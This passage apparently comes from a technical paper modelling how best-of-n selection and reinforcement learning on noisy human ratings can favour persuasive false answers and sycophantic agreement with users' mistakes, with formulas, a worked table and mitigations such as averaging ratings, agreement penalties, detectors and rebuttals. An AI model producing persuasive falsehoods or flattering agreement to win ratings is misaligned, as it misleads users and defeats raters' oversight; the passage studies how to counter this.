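Human ratings also contain noise unrelated to the answer, such as differences in mood or attention. Averaging several ratings reduces this noise, which always makes pairwise comparisons more accurate if true answers have a positive average advantage. In the normal model, averaging also makes the crossover occur earlier.

Let σT and σF be the spreads that would remain if everyone rated every answer, and suppose each rating adds independent normal noise that is equally large for true and false answers. If v is the variance of the noise left after averaging, the pairwise win rate is

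$$W=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_F^2+2v}}\right)$$

The typical maxima of equally large groups tie when they lie this many standard deviations above their means:

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+v}-\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+v}}=\frac{\delta\left(\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+v}+\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+v}\right)}{\sigma_F^2-\sigma_T^2}$$

On the right-hand side, v appears only in the numerator, so more noise means a later tie. The noise adds the same variance to both groups, which makes their spreads more nearly equal. If the spreads are 1 for true answers and 1.1 for false ones, noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises them to 2.24 and 2.28, so the false spread is only 2% larger instead of 10%.

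The table applies this to the worked example, where the average edge is 0.3, true and false answers are equally common, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 2.

| Ratings averaged per answer | Pairwise win rate | Standard deviations above the mean at the tie | True share, n = 10 | True share, n = 100 | True share, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 6.5 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
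| 4 | 56% | 4.1 | 55.8% | 56.1% | 54.8% |
| Very many | 58% | 3.0 | 56.9% | 54.9% | 50.2% |

Less noisy ratings help when selecting from n = 10 answers but hurt at n = 1,000. Noise weakens selection for persuasiveness because many answers win by luck. The simple formula for n* gives about a billion answers with single ratings and 90 without noise.

Developers should still prefer the better ratings, because combining them with a small n gives the highest accuracy in the table. But they need to choose n again after improving the ratings, since an n that was harmless with noisy ratings may be too large for accurate ones.

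This result depends on ratings being equally noisy for true and false answers. If raters disagree more about false answers, single ratings of false answers will be more spread out. Averaging ratings removes some of that extra spread and may delay the crossover.

### Changing the scores

Developers can also keep the selection rule but lower the scores of the answers they are worried about. Shapira and colleagues propose an *agreement penalty* for answers that agree with a user's mistake. It is the smallest reduction in score that stops reinforcement learning from making such answers more common than in the base model.

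The same idea applied to false answers in the normal model gives a penalty of

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\sigma_F^2-\sigma_T^2}{2\beta}-\delta\right)$$

In the worked example with a false spread of 1.1, false answers need no penalty when β is 0.35 or higher. At β = 0.2, subtracting 0.225 from every false answer's score keeps the true share at 50% instead of letting it fall to 24.5%. At β = 0.1, the penalty has to be 0.75 because stronger training gives more weight to the upper tail.

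To apply any such penalty, a developer has to identify which answers should receive it. Agreement with a user is fairly easy to detect, but the system also has to detect when the user is wrong, or it will penalize correct agreement.

An imperfect detector can still help, depending on which false answers it misses. Suppose it removes 90% of the false answers from the worked example with a false spread of 1.1. If it misses a random tenth, the typical maxima tie at more than 200 billion answers instead of about 1,500. If it misses the most persuasive tenth, the best false answer is still in the pool and the tie stays at about 1,500. A detector tested on ordinary false answers could have the same 90% success rate in both cases.

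Showing judges a rebuttal before they score an answer is another way to change the scores, and it doesn't require anyone to know the truth beforehand. The critiques in Arcadia Alignment's programming experiment worked this way. In the normal model, the benefit depends on which false answers lose approval. Suppose rebuttals prevent any false answer in the worked example from scoring above 2 and leave all other scores unchanged. The average score of false answers falls by only 0.015, but best-of-100 accuracy rises from about 55% to about 90%. Lowering every false answer's score by 0.015 would barely change accuracy.

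Real rebuttals can also lower the scores of true answers, especially when the truth is complicated and the objection is simple. Developers could test for this on questions with known answers by comparing how much approval the highest-scoring true and false answers lose after judges read the rebuttals.
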